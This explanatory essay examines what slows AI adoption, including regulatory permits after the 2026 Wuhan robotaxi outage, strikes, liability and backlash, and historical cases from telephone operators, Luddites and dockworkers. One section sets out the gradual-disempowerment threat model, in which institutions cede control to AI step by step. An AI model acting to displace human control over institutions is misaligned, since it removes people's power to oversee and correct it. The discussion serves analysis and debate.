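# Societal brakes on AI adoption and how automation could remove them

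## What slows the adoption of AI

Adopting artificial intelligence (AI) means using it in real work and decisions, such as reading hospital scans, settling insurance claims or driving taxis. Adoption usually lags behind what the technology can do. Staff need training, regulators take months to decide on permits, unions bargain, courts award damages, and neighbours object to new data centres. A brake is anything in society that slows adoption, intentionally or not. Some brakes get stronger when AI does harm, as one did in China in the spring of 2026.

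### The robotaxi freeze in China

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 driverless taxis run by Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, stopped in the streets of Wuhan, China. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) reports that some stood on overpasses and elevated roads, and that passengers sat in them for up to two hours. The police suspected a system fault and reported no injuries, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). The next day Apollo Go stopped taking orders throughout Wuhan.

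The national response took longer. In April three government bodies, including the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, met officials from the cities that had robotaxis and told local governments to review their safety monitoring. Regulators had stopped issuing new licences for driverless cars by 29 April, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). No company could add cars to its fleet, start a new test or move into another city. Existing services elsewhere continued, including those of Baidu's rival Pony AI in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen.

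Regulators finished an industry-wide review in late June and began issuing permits again, gradually and only in some cities, as The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) reported in July. By August people in Wuhan could hail robotaxis again, but only in outlying districts away from the busiest roads. As of early September Baidu had not publicly explained the fault. In October the carmaker Xpeng announced a licence to carry paying passengers in driverless taxis in Guangzhou, according to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026).

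A societal brake on AI adoption works only if someone notices the harm, someone decides that it calls for action, and someone has the power to slow the rollout. In Wuhan, stranded robotaxi passengers called for help and the police put out a notice. The ministries decided that the harm called for action, and they had the power to act on it because a robotaxi company cannot expand without a permit.

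A similar failure in San Francisco in December 2025 had a different outcome. A power cut knocked out the traffic signals, and cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, blocked roads and got in the way of emergency vehicles. Waymo had 800 to 1,000 cars in its fleet. At a hearing in March, the head of the city's emergency department complained that her responders were having to move the cars themselves, but her department does not issue Waymo's permits. Waymo changed its software, Gioino reports, and no federal rule followed. The United States has no federal law on the safety of autonomous vehicles.

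California does have a regulator with the power to act, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), and it had used that power two years earlier. On 2 October 2023 a car belonging to Cruise, the robotaxi unit of General Motors, ran over a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and dragged her 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October because, according to its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), the cars were unsafe for the public and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise had shown regulators and police snippets of video after the crash, according to Route Fifty's *California suspends Cruise robotaxis, and questions mount* (2023). Officials who depend on a company for evidence see only what it shows them. Within days Cruise grounded its entire fleet, as Fortune (2023) reported, although the order still allowed it to test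 with a safety driver in the car.

### Constant friction and responsive brakes

Constant friction slows harmful and harmless adoption equally. For example, training staff to use a new system takes weeks whether the system is good or bad. A responsive brake tightens as harm or risk rises, which is called negative feedback in control theory. China's permit system contains both. Applying for a licence is constant friction, because careful and careless operators both have to do it, while the freeze of April 2026 was a response to a particular failure.

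If a constant friction disappears, adoption speeds up everywhere, and society mainly loses time to prepare. That loss can be serious, because slow adoption keeps the number of systems in use small while people discover their faults. Losing a responsive brake does a different kind of damage, because harm can then grow without meeting resistance.

Chinese regulators have used the robotaxi permit system to respond to fears about jobs as well as to a technical failure. In 2024, Wuhan residents protested because they feared that Apollo Go would put taxi drivers out of work. To calm them, regulators froze approvals late that year and did not resume them until early 2025, according to The Star.

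Responsive brakes differ in strength and in delay. Strength, which engineers call gain, is how much a brake slows adoption for a given amount of harm. The response to the Wuhan failure was strong in the city, where the whole fleet stopped, and weaker in the rest of China, where fleets stopped growing but kept running. The federal response to San Francisco's stalled cars slowed adoption little, if at all.

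Delay is the time from a harm until the response to it changes what is deployed. It was one day in Wuhan, up to four weeks across China and 22 days for Cruise. Whether four weeks is long depends on the speed of adoption, since a company that adds vehicles one at a time can't do much in a month, but a software firm can update every customer overnight. If the delay is long, a strong brake may also restrict systems that have already changed.

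This section concerns adoption rather than development, which is the making of new models. A developer can train a better model while hospitals and banks are still debating whether to use the last one, and adoption can spread for years on models that already exist. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report written mostly at Google DeepMind, conservatively estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years. Employers would therefore have a growing incentive to use existing models even if development stopped completely. Some brakes slow both adoption and development. The Chinese freeze blocked new road tests as well as new services, and a town that rejects a data centre turns away computing power that could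 have trained or run models.

### The brakes in question

Six brakes need separate judgement, because they draw their force from different places.

- Workers' resistance slows AI when employees strike, bargain or drag their feet, so that automating their work costs the employer more or takes longer.
- Tasks that wait for a person hold a whole process to the pace of the one step that only a human can do or sign.
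- Liability makes a firm pay for the damage its systems cause, which gives that firm and others a reason to hold back.
- Public backlash slows AI when customers stay away, neighbours fight data centres and voters turn on the politicians who backed them.
- Regulation slows AI when an authority withholds permission to deploy, attaches conditions to it or takes it away.
- Refusal by insiders works when the staff, officials or soldiers who would have to carry out a deployment decline to do so.

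In practice, public backlash and regulation overlap. The 2024 protests in Wuhan slowed robotaxis only because regulators responded to them. Axios' *How the AI backlash could cost investors* notes that SpaceX's share prospectus warns that unrest or government restrictions could hurt its ability to deploy AI. Axios also shows that past resistance to technology has had mixed results, since the Luddites' resistance to machinery failed but protests helped to slow nuclear power.

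The second brake is the bottleneck, a step that limits the speed of a whole process because it cannot be sped up with the rest. Genewein and colleagues point out that if many cognitive tasks still require people after machines take over the others, the pressure to automate the remaining tasks will rise.

### How far automation has got

Any brake on AI adoption that depends on the need for people also depends on how much work AI can already do. The best-known measure for office and creative work is the Remote Labor Index, built by Scale Labs and the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. According to The Decoder, it consists of 240 real projects, worth $144,000 in all or about $600 each, collected from 358 freelancers. The projects range from architecture and animation to data analysis. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and produces the finished work. Human evaluators compare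 the result with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's version is at least as good.

The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a top score of 15.8%, achieved by Anthropic's Fable 5. Its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, reached 41.3% in November 2026. The results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists scores between 17.9% and 21.3% for three other recent models, so one system is well ahead of the field.

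The index measures ability under test conditions, not how many clients have replaced a freelancer. A score of 41.3% does not mean that AI can do 41.3% of jobs. The projects are digital and come with a written brief, whereas most jobs also involve working out what needs doing and dealing with other people. Part of the early rise in scores came from a better setup for the AI agents. By the time Fable 5 scored 15.8%, testers were allowing up to 24 hours per project and having a second agent criticise the first one's drafts.

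The best model still falls short of the professional on more than half the projects, so someone has to check its work to find the failures. The Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge for this, but the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human evaluators had passed 6.25%. The Center also found that a job's length poorly predicted its difficulty for AI. The models it tested took minutes to finish some coding projects that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music.

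Layoff announcements show what employers say they are doing. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed staff find new work, tallies the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. From January to October 2026, employers cited AI for 121,401 cuts, about a fifth of all those announced, according to Cameron in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*. Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) reports that November added 20,992, up from 1,265 in October, for a total of 142,393 so far that year. Consumer-goods makers and insurers had joined technology companies in citing AI. Procter & Gamble gave it as one of its reasons for planning to cut 20% to 30% of its product-supply staff by 2030.

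These numbers rely on the reasons employers give. Kate Fortmueller, who studies film and television labour at Georgia State University, told Cameron that AI often looks like a convenient excuse for cuts that executives wanted anyway. Some announced cuts also never happen. The tally can also miss firms that stop hiring juniors without laying anyone off, because they have no cuts to announce. AI's share of announced cuts has grown partly because other cuts have fallen. Employers announced 692,510 cuts of all kinds through November, down 41% on the year before, according to Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*. AI-cited cuts rose 160% over the same period. Together, these changes raised AI's share of the total from under 5% to 21%.

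Economists at the bank Goldman Sachs see no wave of AI layoffs across the labour market so far. In the 2027 outlook that Cameron quotes, they expect little hiring and little firing through next year, with a larger effect from AI in the years after. They add that the full effect may stay hidden until a recession, because routine jobs fell sharply in past recessions and did not come back. Their judgement is about the national total, so particular trades may still have lost jobs. The latest official figures do not settle much either, because a single month's net change cannot separate AI from everything else that affects employment. US employers shed 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, yet unemployment fell to 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

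### Which brakes outlast the need for people

The best score on the index rose about sixteenfold in a little over a year, while total employment shows no comparable change. Some of that gap is lag, as Fable 5.2 is only a few weeks old, and some is due to societal brakes on adoption. In Cameron's summary, Era Dabla-Norris and Anton Korinek, writing for the Peterson Institute for International Economics, contrast a runaway scenario of widespread job displacement with one in which regulation and public scepticism keep the effects on workers manageable. The milder scenario depends on those brakes holding while AI takes over more of the work, and it is not obvious that all of them would.

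A strike hurts an employer who cannot produce without the strikers. Once machines can do the work, the same strike may do the employer little harm, so this brake can weaken without any change in the law. Brakes that rest on law or public anger may last longer, because a regulator can refuse a permit to a company that employs nobody, and people who have lost their jobs can still vote. Fast automation might even strengthen these brakes by giving more people a reason to resist, as the fear of it did in Wuhan in 2024. But some argue that institutions serve people because they need them, in which case legal brakes would also weaken in time. Anyone deciding which brakes to rely on and which to replace has to judge which effect is larger for each brake.

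Weakening a brake can sometimes be beneficial, because brakes also delay benefits. Gioino reports that Tony Han, the founder of the Chinese robotaxi company WeRide, has said driverless cars will probably never be perfectly safe but will be ten times safer than human drivers within a decade. Han has a commercial interest in that forecast, but if it is even partly right, a freeze on robotaxis will eventually lead to deaths that a looser rule would have prevented. The Chinese freeze of 2026 also held back WeRide and Pony AI, although their cars were not among those that had stopped in Wuhan.

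## How to test whether a brake depends on human work

### Why automation might weaken legal brakes too

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case that institutions serve people because they need them. In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, they argue that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state without any machine seizing power. Employers and governments would hand one task after another to AI, each for a sensible reason, until human wishes had little effect on what these institutions did.

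They begin by observing that economies and governments broadly serve human interests today, despite exceptions such as wars and pollution. *Gradual disempowerment*, a summary by the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, points out that people have on the whole become more numerous, richer and longer-lived. Explicit and implicit control help to keep things that way. People exercise explicit control when they vote or choose what to buy. They have implicit control because firms and states rely on their labour and thinking. A government that wants revenue has a reason to keep its workers healthy and educated, and an employer that wants output has to offer terms that people will accept.

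AI could end a government's reliance on its citizens' work. Much of the pressure to automate comes from competition, since a firm that keeps people in jobs that machines do better will lose business to one that doesn't. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's authors, told 80,000 Hours in January 2026 that letting a human surgeon operate would eventually look irresponsible. Once companies had automated, a government could collect its revenue from them and would have less to lose by neglecting schools or ignoring protests.

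Explicit control through votes and purchases weakens next, because it depends on people's work. People without wages have less to spend, so firms have less reason to make what they want. A government that ignores an election today risks strikes and a shrinking economy, but it would risk much less if machines did the producing. Governments today also rely on officials to carry out their orders and on soldiers, who might refuse to. Duvenaud said that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." He expects that people living on state payments would campaign full-time for larger ones, and that governments would come to see this pressure as a threat.

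The history fits this argument but does not prove it. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Duvenaud, noted that liberal democracy appeared at around the time of the Industrial Revolution, when states began to gain power from educated and productive citizens, but many other things changed in the same period. States and employers have also needed workers without treating them well. Duvenaud mentions North Korea, whose people have almost no say in their government. Plantation owners in the American South depended entirely on enslaved labour. The need for labour protects people only if they can withhold it, and workers in both places could not safely refuse to work.

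### What law, property and votes can do without labour

People's rights depend on more than their labour. Pensioners have stopped working, yet they vote, own houses and draw pensions that politicians are afraid to cut. Democracies also tax and regulate wealth that took few workers to create. Norway taxes oil profits at 78%, and most of the people who benefit have never worked in the oil industry.

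*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the paper, applies this reasoning to AI. Wages may disappear, but people would still own the capital and so receive the income from automated production. If AI systems somehow earned income of their own, governments could tax it at more than 50%. A few owners and officials might end up with nearly all the power, but according to the notes, it is hard to see why they would then let themselves lose it. The notes give a rough guess that a future in which everyone loses power, even though AI does what its users intend, is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with aims of its own.

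The objection is less reassuring about societal brakes than it first appears, because most people would be in much the same position whether power had passed to machines or to a few dozen owners and officials. They could not slow anything down by stopping work. The notes include a similar concession, that states lose an incentive to look after citizens whose labour has no economic value.

Kulveit and colleagues answer such objections by arguing that the pressures spread. Economic power shapes what people read and what governments decide, and changes in culture and politics then alter the economy. A tax on AI companies therefore depends on a government that those companies have not already won over. Norway had a parliament, courts and a free press long before it found oil, whereas several Gulf monarchies have used oil money to avoid sharing power. In Wiblin's write-up of the interview, Duvenaud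 gives the example of English aristocrats, who owned the land but missed out on the new wealth. By that reasoning, people may keep legal ownership of things that come to matter less.

Duvenaud says the biggest reason for hope is that AI advisers loyal to their users could warn citizens of what was happening and help them respond. But a government might keep the most obedient systems for itself and allow the public only restricted versions. He thinks it is unclear which effect would be stronger.

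In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects on sociological grounds that Kulveit and colleagues model only feedback that makes the risk worse and leave out the negative feedback that would hold it back. He argues that societies interpret what is happening to them and organise in response. He imagines one bloc of people whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry and an opposing movement of people who have lost jobs or autonomy to it.

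He is right that a forecast is incomplete if it ignores resistance, but resistance needs force as well as numbers, and his evidence of its force is mixed. He notes that machine-breaking in nineteenth-century England often had only a short-lived effect, and that today's protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. He also suggests that the skilled professionals AI now threatens may be better placed to organise than earlier workers were. Whether organising gives them any leverage depends on what their employers lose when they strike.

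### Four questions to ask of any brake

Neither side of this debate can be right about every brake. Four questions help to locate the source of a particular brake's force.

- Who notices the harm? It may be staff, customers, neighbours, an inspector or nobody at all.
- What can they withhold? Workers can withhold labour, customers money, regulators permission and voters support.
- How much output stops if they withhold it? Output includes anything the organisation would miss, such as bills that it can't send out.
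- How soon can someone or something replace them? The replacement may be a manager, a new recruit, another supplier or a machine.

A brake's human dependence is the share of its force that comes from needing people to do the work. We can estimate it by answering the questions twice, first for the workplace as it is now and then assuming that machines do most of the work. If the answers barely change, human dependence is low.

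Suppose taxi drivers in Wuhan went on strike against robotaxis. If nearly every taxi had a driver, the strike would leave passengers stranded. Once robotaxis could carry most passengers, a strike would send customers to the companies the drivers opposed. The licence freeze of April 2026 would have the same effect in both cases, because a robotaxi company could not go to another regulator. Automation can still make harm harder to notice, because a driverless car has nobody on board whose job is to report a fault.

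Automation can also strengthen a brake by leaving a few workers in charge of equipment that the rest of production depends on. This creates a chokepoint, where a small group can halt much of the output by stopping work. Dockers have won strong contracts from such positions.

The effect of a strike depends on how much output stops and how long the employer takes to replace the strikers. Multiplying the share of output that stops by the number of days it stays stopped gives a rough estimate of the loss. A strike that halts everything for six days loses the employer six days' output, while one that halts 3% of output for 22 days loses about two-thirds of a day's output. These figures roughly match two American telephone strikes that took place 64 years apart.

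### Telephone strikes from 1919 to 1983

In April 1919 about 8,000 telephone operators in New England went on strike. They connected each call by hand at a switchboard, so most of the region lost telephone service. The company could not recruit and train thousands of replacements in a few days. Within a week the strikers had won higher pay and union recognition.

Four years later New England's operators struck again and lost. *Phone Girls in Grim Fight Against the Bell Combine* (Simons, 1923) reported from Boston that the New England Telephone Company was trying to crush the strike. Manual switchboards still handled most calls, so automation does not explain the different result. The introduction to a modern reprint of Simons attributes the defeat to the decline of the wave of labour unrest that followed the First World War. An employer can outlast or replace strikers more easily when other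 workers are less willing to support them.

Dial telephones gradually allowed callers to make local calls without an operator. In the early 1940s, operators still connected about half of the country's local calls and all of its long-distance ones, according to Washington Area Spark, a local history site. The next big strike mainly disrupted the calls that needed operators. When about 350,000 telephone workers walked out in April 1947, people with dial phones could still make local calls, but long-distance service fell to under a quarter of its usual level by one account and to 40% by another. Both figures could be right for different stages of the strike, which lasted more than a month.

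The strikers stopped most long-distance calls but still lost. The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), whose Bell System ran nearly all US telephone service, refused to settle nationally. It made separate agreements with regional groups of workers, which quickly broke the union, according to POTs and PANs' *Telecom Strikes*. Workers founded the Communications Workers of America (CWA) afterward.

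When 200,000 CWA members struck in 1968, Time's *Telephones* reported only minor breakdowns. Even long-distance calls got through, and the union's president used them to reach 19 of his strike teams without delay. About 38,000 New York Telephone employees stayed out for more than seven months in 1971 and 1972. One of them recalled in Dissent's *Work & Technology in Telephone* that they lost the strike, and that over the next decade new technology helped strip them of skills, jobs and union strength.

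The August 1983 strike was much larger. Three unions called out 675,000 workers on strike, and the CWA's members stayed out for 22 days. Ruben (1984), in *Economy improves; bargaining problems persist in 1983*, calls it the largest US stoppage since the steel strike of 1946. The Bell System was handling 561 million calls a day, according to Time's *A trend-setting settlement*, and most went through as usual. The Christian Science Monitor's *US phone union hopes for new strike talks soon* reported delays for people who wanted directory information or an operator's help, but calls that people dialled themselves went through smoothly.

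During the 1983 telephone strike, news reports described basic telephone service as 97% automated, according to *The Line You Have Reached... Disconnect It!* (Cabins, 2010), a strike supporter's account that a website republished in 2010. That figure cannot cover every kind of call. During another strike three years later, an AT&T spokesman told The Harvard Crimson that about 10% of the company's long-distance calls still needed an operator.

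AT&T also had 250,000 managers who could stand in for strikers, according to Cabins, commonly in 12-hour shifts six days a week. The American Postal Workers Union's *Labor History* (2025) likewise describes shifts of more than 12 hours. Companies that promote from within have many managers who can do this work. When Pacific Bell's workers struck in 1989, a company spokeswoman told the Los Angeles Times that service was "still pretty good", partly because many managers had once done the strikers' jobs.

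### What the 1983 strikers still won

The 1983 strikers got a better deal than the state of the telephone service would suggest. Before the settlement, AT&T offered senior employees a 3.5% raise in the first year, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Union officials consider new phone company offer* (1983). The final contract gave workers at the top of each pay grade 5.5% immediately and 1.5% in each of the next two years, plus possible cost-of-living increases. AT&T also dropped a plan to make workers pay up to a quarter of basic medical insurance costs, Cabins reports.

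The unions had gone into the talks mainly to protect jobs, but they won less on that. Workers whose jobs disappeared could get up to $2,500 for retraining, relocation or other costs, and long-serving staff who left because of new technology could receive up to $22,200. Workers the company moved to lower-paid jobs kept their old pay for three years, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Automation turns job security into major union battle cry*. AT&T also agreed to fund a $36 million training programme, about $53 for each worker covered by the contract. It did not guarantee anyone's job, so in effect it could keep automating in return for these payments.

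AT&T conceded this much for reasons that had little to do with telephone calls. To settle a government antitrust case, it had agreed to break up the Bell System on 1 January 1984, less than five months after the strike began. The break-up required a great deal of clerical work, and the typists, data processors and filing clerks who would have done it were on strike. Cabins argues that their absence crippled the company's information processing, and that managers wanted peace during the break-up. Cabins also attributes the concessions partly to sabotage. Pacific Telephone alone reported 227 incidents.

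Cabins sets out to show that clerical workers had power, and does not measure how far the paperwork fell behind. AT&T's wealth is another possible explanation for the contract. A spokesman for the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, called the contract a landmark but warned against drawing national trends from it, because few unions bargain with the world's largest company. Still, the clerical work shows why the share of output that stops has to include more than the service customers see. Clerical workers would find it hard to gain the same advantage now, because typing, filing and data entry are among the easiest office tasks to automate.

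Telephone unions later regained some leverage even though automation continued. Marxists Internet Archive's *Worker Resistance* points out that strikes had always delayed repairs and new installations, but that this did little damage to a monopoly, whose customers had nowhere else to go. Once rival companies sold telephone and data lines, a business tired of waiting for an installer could switch, so the same workers doing the same job could cost their employer more by striking. In 1998, a strike at the regional company US West lasted about two weeks, and one at another regional company, Southern New England Telephone, lasted nearly a month. Both ended in agreements.

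Competition is only part of the explanation. In 1989, when local telephone companies still had few rivals, 60,000 workers struck for 17 weeks against NYNEX, which served New York and New England. ZNetwork describes the result as one of labour's few big strike victories of the decade and emphasises how thoroughly the unions had mobilised their members. A strike can therefore succeed even when automated equipment keeps running, but strikers may have to hold out for much longer than the New England operators of 1919, who needed less than a week.

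### When a strike hastens automation

A costly strike also gives employers a reason to replace the strikers. The usual example is the New York elevator strike of September 1945. About 15,000 elevator operators, doormen and maintenance workers walked out, and huge numbers of office workers could not reach their desks. By the four questions this was a powerful brake, because work stopped in whole office towers and most building owners had no quick substitute for the operators.

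However, manufacturers had offered a substitute since around 1900, an elevator that passengers could run themselves, but many people were afraid to ride without an operator. After the war, building owners began to install automatic elevators in large numbers. The number of operators fell from 35,000 in 1950 to 10,000 in 1963. According to the popular account, the strike persuaded owners that depending on operators was riskier than asking passengers to run the elevators themselves.

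The evidence for that account is thin. The order of events fits, but 35,000 operators were still at work five years after the strike, and most of the decline came later. In the meantime, automatic controls improved, wages rose, and developers built new office towers where they could install automatic elevators from the start. Any of these changes could have removed the operators without a strike. The strike may have brought the change forward by some years, but it is impossible to tell how many from the fall in numbers alone. A comparison with cities that had no such strike would be more informative. If operators disappeared just as quickly there, the strike of 1945 probably made little difference.

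## Workers' power to resist automation

Workers have slowed the adoption of machines in three ways: striking, persuading governments to ban the machines, and destroying them. A ban requires a government that fears angry workers more than it wants what the machines produce. Destruction requires a crowd that can reach the machines and too few police to protect them. Strikes, and bargaining backed by the threat of one, work only if the employer would lose money when workers stopped, so this method depends the most on employers needing human workers.

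### Bans on machines

In 1589 William Lee, an English clergyman, built a frame that knitted stockings much faster than people could by hand. According to the traditional story, Elizabeth I refused him a patent because the frame would deprive her poor subjects of work. Over the next century, craft guilds, which controlled who could enter a trade, campaigned in continental Europe against a loom that let one person weave a dozen or more ribbons at once. Several cities banned it, and in 1685 the Holy Roman Emperor did too.

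Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist at Oxford, argues in *The Technology Trap* (2019) that these rulers had good reasons to oppose new machines, which brought them little and might lead out-of-work weavers to riot. In his account, British governments began to support mechanization in the eighteenth century, once competition with other states made it dangerous to fall behind and the merchants and manufacturers who profited from machines had gained influence in Parliament. A 1769 law made wrecking a mill punishable by death.

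The economic historian Joel Mokyr also stresses that Parliament repeatedly sided with inventors against workers who petitioned it. He adds that because Europe was divided into rival states, a technique banned in one could be used in another. Basel allowed the ribbon loom and became a centre of ribbon-making. Lee's frame spread in England without a royal patent, and by 1811 the Midlands had about 25,000 of them. Guilds may also have resisted less than their reputation suggests. The historian S. R. Epstein argued that they trained apprentices and helped spread new techniques.

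The freeze on robotaxi approvals after the 2024 Wuhan protests fits Frey's account, but it lasted only a few months. A government that wants to lead in AI has the same reason to lift a ban that Parliament had for refusing to impose one.

### The Luddites and the Swing riots

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816. In the first year they smashed roughly 1,000 knitting frames, about 4% of those in the Midlands. In Yorkshire, wool finishers attacked the machines that were replacing them, and a group of Luddites killed a factory owner. Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime in 1812. Weinberg's *Will the AI backlash spill into the streets?* reports that Parliament sent about 12,000 troops and that more than a dozen people were executed. Some employers raised pay for a time, but the machines remained in use.

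Farm labourers had more success in the Swing riots, which began in Kent in August 1830. The riots were named after "Captain Swing", the invented leader whose name rioters signed on threatening letters. Threshing, which loosens grain from its husk, had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income, and a horse-driven threshing machine raised output per worker about fivefold. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) count more than 3,000 riots in 45 counties and report that rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. The army restored order, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, though the authorities commuted most of them.

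To estimate how much threshing machines contributed to the riots, Caprettini and Voth used newspaper advertisements and farm surveys to identify which of 9,674 parishes had them. The probability of a riot was 26.1% in parishes with a threshing machine and 13.6% in those without. But farmers might have been more or less likely to buy machines in places where there was already unrest, so the economists also compared parishes by soil type. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay, so soil affected where the machines were adopted. It had made no difference to unrest before 1830. Once the machines had spread, parishes with lighter soil had more of them and more riots.

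By this method, each additional recorded machine led to more than six additional riots, compared with about 0.4 by the simpler one. The larger estimate is hard to take literally because each recorded machine probably represents several. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those had advertised one. The evidence that machines caused riots is much stronger than any estimate of how many riots they caused.

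The machines led to fewer riots where labourers could find work elsewhere. In the half of parishes closer to manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which poor families used to graze animals. Caprettini and Voth treat these comparisons as suggestive. Voth told the American Economic Association that the riots, like a wildfire, needed the right conditions as well as a trigger.

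The evidence is less clear on how long the riots kept the machines away. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, in *Captain Swing* (1969), judged that threshing machines did not return on the old scale, which would make the riots the most successful machine-breaking of the century. In a 2017 draft of *Rage Against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth reported that adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the areas that had rioted. They left that finding out of the published paper, so it deserves less weight than the rest. Steam-driven threshing machines spread from the 1840s in any case.

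The riots may also have changed who could vote. The general election of 1831 was in effect a referendum on a bill to reform Parliament. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies and found that pro-reform candidates did better where there had been more riots. Their basic estimate attributes about half of the reformers' gains since 1830 to the riots. A second method, based on travel time from the village where the riots began, attributes all of the gains to them. Saiegh (2024), in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, argues that the higher estimates are a statistical artefact.

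Members of Parliament seem to have been less easily frightened than voters. In *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize* (2019), Aidt and Franck studied how members voted on the Reform Bill in March 1831. They found that peaceful campaigning influenced the vote and violence in towns had some influence, but rural violence did not.

The labourers themselves got little from reform. The Act of 1832 raised the electorate from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%, but the labourers still could not vote. Both main parties had supported suppressing the riots. In 1834 the reformed Parliament made poor relief harsher.

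Crowds would find it harder to stop AI by destroying machines than to stop mechanical threshing that way. Threshing machines stood in barns in the villages whose workers they replaced. An AI model can run in many data centres at once, and its operator can move the work from one to another. Violence could still frighten voters and politicians, but the Luddites' experience suggests that politicians may respond by sending troops instead of passing reforms.

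### What dockers sold in 1960

Dockers on the US West Coast instead accepted mechanization in exchange for money. Their work rules had limited the size of loads, fixed the number of men in a gang and required them to handle some cargo more than once. Under the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), their union, the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU), gave up most of these restrictions. In return, the association, which represents port employers, agreed to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million. The fund would pay retirement and other benefits, and guarantee a minimum weekly income to dockers who lost hours because of the new methods.

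The guarantee covered only fully registered dockers and clerks, not casual workers. It did not apply when hours fell because trade was slack, and if the fund ran short, payments would shrink in proportion. Employers could withhold up to $13,650, a full day's contribution, for each day of a stoppage that broke the agreement, so the union had traded away some of its freedom to strike as well as its work rules.

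Containers then cut the dock labour needed to unload and load a ship from 11,088 hours to about 850, according to Waterfront Action's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement*. But the West Coast dock workforce fell only 10% between 1960 and 1970, from 16,002 to 14,381, according to Air Freight News. In 1963 the union even demanded that employers mechanise faster, because it believed they were raising output by working the men harder.

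The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) strongly resisted automation on the East and Gulf coasts, but this did not prevent job losses. The workforce there fell by 35% over the same decade, from 27,998 to 18,197. These losses do not prove that selling consent saves more jobs than resisting, because the Vietnam War brought extra cargo to the Pacific ports and shipping was moving out of the old New York piers.

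The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) eventually won a guaranteed annual income for members who worked fewer hours because of containers, according to *Strife on the Waterfront a Reaction to 1950s Technology* (Levinson, 2012). In New York, a charge on containers was still funding these payments in 2005.

Dockers on both US coasts had enough power to keep a share of the savings from containerization. *Why Containerization Didn't Reduce Ocean Shipping Costs, At First* (Bridgman, 2021) finds that labour costs at major US ports fell little despite enormous gains in productivity, and attributes this to market power in the ports. This was a success for the dockers, but shippers and their customers had to wait longer for cheaper freight.

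Neither side in the 1960 deal foresaw that clerks would plan loading on computers, or that warehouses would move miles inland, beyond the union's reach. Disputes over who should do this work have continued since. In 1971 the ILWU began a strike that stopped work for a total of 134 days. Its demands included control of container work and a guarantee of a full week's pay.

The West Coast dockworkers' union still accepts automation in exchange for job and income security. The Pacific Maritime Association's *PMA-ILWU Contract* summarises the current agreement, in which both sides accept that robots will replace some equipment operators. In return, the union's members get the maintenance and repair work, and registered dockers who cannot find full-time work can receive a guaranteed weekly income. However, it is hard for the union to withdraw its consent later. When opponents appealed against a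 permit for an automation project at a Los Angeles terminal in 2019, the Pacific Maritime Association (2019) replied that its agreements with the union had allowed for automation since 1960.

### The East Coast dock contract of 2024

Members of the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) struck for three days in October 2024. They won a 62% pay rise over six years, taking the top hourly rate from $39 to $63, according to Fortune (2025). FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract* reports that the agreement covers 24,000 workers.

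The *Master Contract* signed by USMX, an employers' group, bans fully automated terminals and equipment, defined as "devoid of human interaction", until 30 September 2030. It also forbids using remotely operated cranes to move containers between ship and shore. Employers may install new remotely operated cranes in the container yards, but must provide at least one operator per crane while trucks and ships are both being served.

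An employer who wants other new technology has to notify the union and negotiate for up to 120 days. If they cannot agree, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the dispute. After up to another 30 days, the dispute goes to an arbitrator, who must rule within 30 days of the hearing's end. The process can take seven months, plus the time for the hearing. The arbitrator's decision is final, so the union can delay partial automation but cannot veto it.

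The strike changed pay more than it changed the rules on automation. An earlier contract had already banned fully automated terminals, as FreightWaves reported at the time. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* identifies the new gain as guaranteed jobs where employers introduce partial automation. The union had earlier said it would accept no semi-automation, according to The Maritime Executive. It also had political help from Donald Trump, who met its leaders in December 2024, a month before taking office, and came out strongly against port automation.

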